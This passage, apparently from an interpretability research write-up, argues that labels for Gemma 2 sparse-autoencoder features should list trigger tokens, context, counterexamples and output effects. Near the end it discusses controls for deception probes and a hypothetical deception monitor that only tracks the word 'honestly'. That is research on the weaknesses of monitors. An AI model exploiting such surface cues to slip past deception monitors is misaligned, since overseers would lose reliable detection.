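The agent's results support this. Before any revision, labels for features in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B passed 92% of the tests with fitting sentences and 94% of those with near misses. Labels for features in layer 24 passed 86% and 74%. On inspection, many layer-0 features responded to pieces of words, capital letters or punctuation. Of the 100 features studied with scans, the agent went beyond the first scan for only five, all in layer 18.

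Word labels also take little compute to produce. One scan of the whole vocabulary takes about 512,000 token positions and covers every feature at once, while the corpus behind Neuronpedia's examples has 4.7 million. Word labels are easy to test too. A single sentence with "weather" that leaves the unit inactive refutes the label "active on every 'weather'". The label "meteorology" is much harder to refute, because people first have to agree on what counts as meteorology.

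Paulo and colleagues found that explanations scored lower in the earliest layers of Gemma 2 9B than in later ones. The explainer model may have given concepts where a list of tokens would have been better. It described one layer-0 feature as "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", which could well be a theme imposed on a few unrelated words. Comparing such labels with plain token lists would show whether this is why the early layers scored lower.

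### What a label should state

A good label should start by listing the tokens that trigger the unit, precisely enough for a program to check. Ordinary phrases are often too vague for this. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations that Huang and colleagues examined contain "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. They suggest that explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better.

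The label should then state what context these tokens need, even if they need none. For the "Despite" feature, a list of tokens without the preceding word would be useless. Naming the texts the examples came from and the range of activations they cover also helps, since a label may hold only for one dataset or only for the strongest activations.

Researchers should also report the counterexamples they tried, including those that failed to refute the label. Gupta and colleagues recommend controls that share surface cues with the target concept but are not examples of it, such as sarcasm for a deception probe. A concept label also needs testing on passages that express the concept without the usual words. If nobody has run these tests, researchers should state that alongside the label.

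The last item is the unit's effect on the output, which often differs from what activates it. Liu and colleagues had well-supported descriptions of both for 215 features, and the two descriptions had different meanings for 70.7% of them. For example, one feature is active on words about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. The 70.7% figure is approximate because a language model made the classifications, which the researchers reviewed, and two human annotators agreed on the type of relation for only 70% of a smaller sample.

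For the hypothetical monitor, the label might read: "Active on the word 'honestly', alone or in any sentence. Active in 50 innocent messages with the word and inactive in 6 deceptive messages without it. Effect on output not yet measured." A reader could tell from this label that a text search could do the same job.
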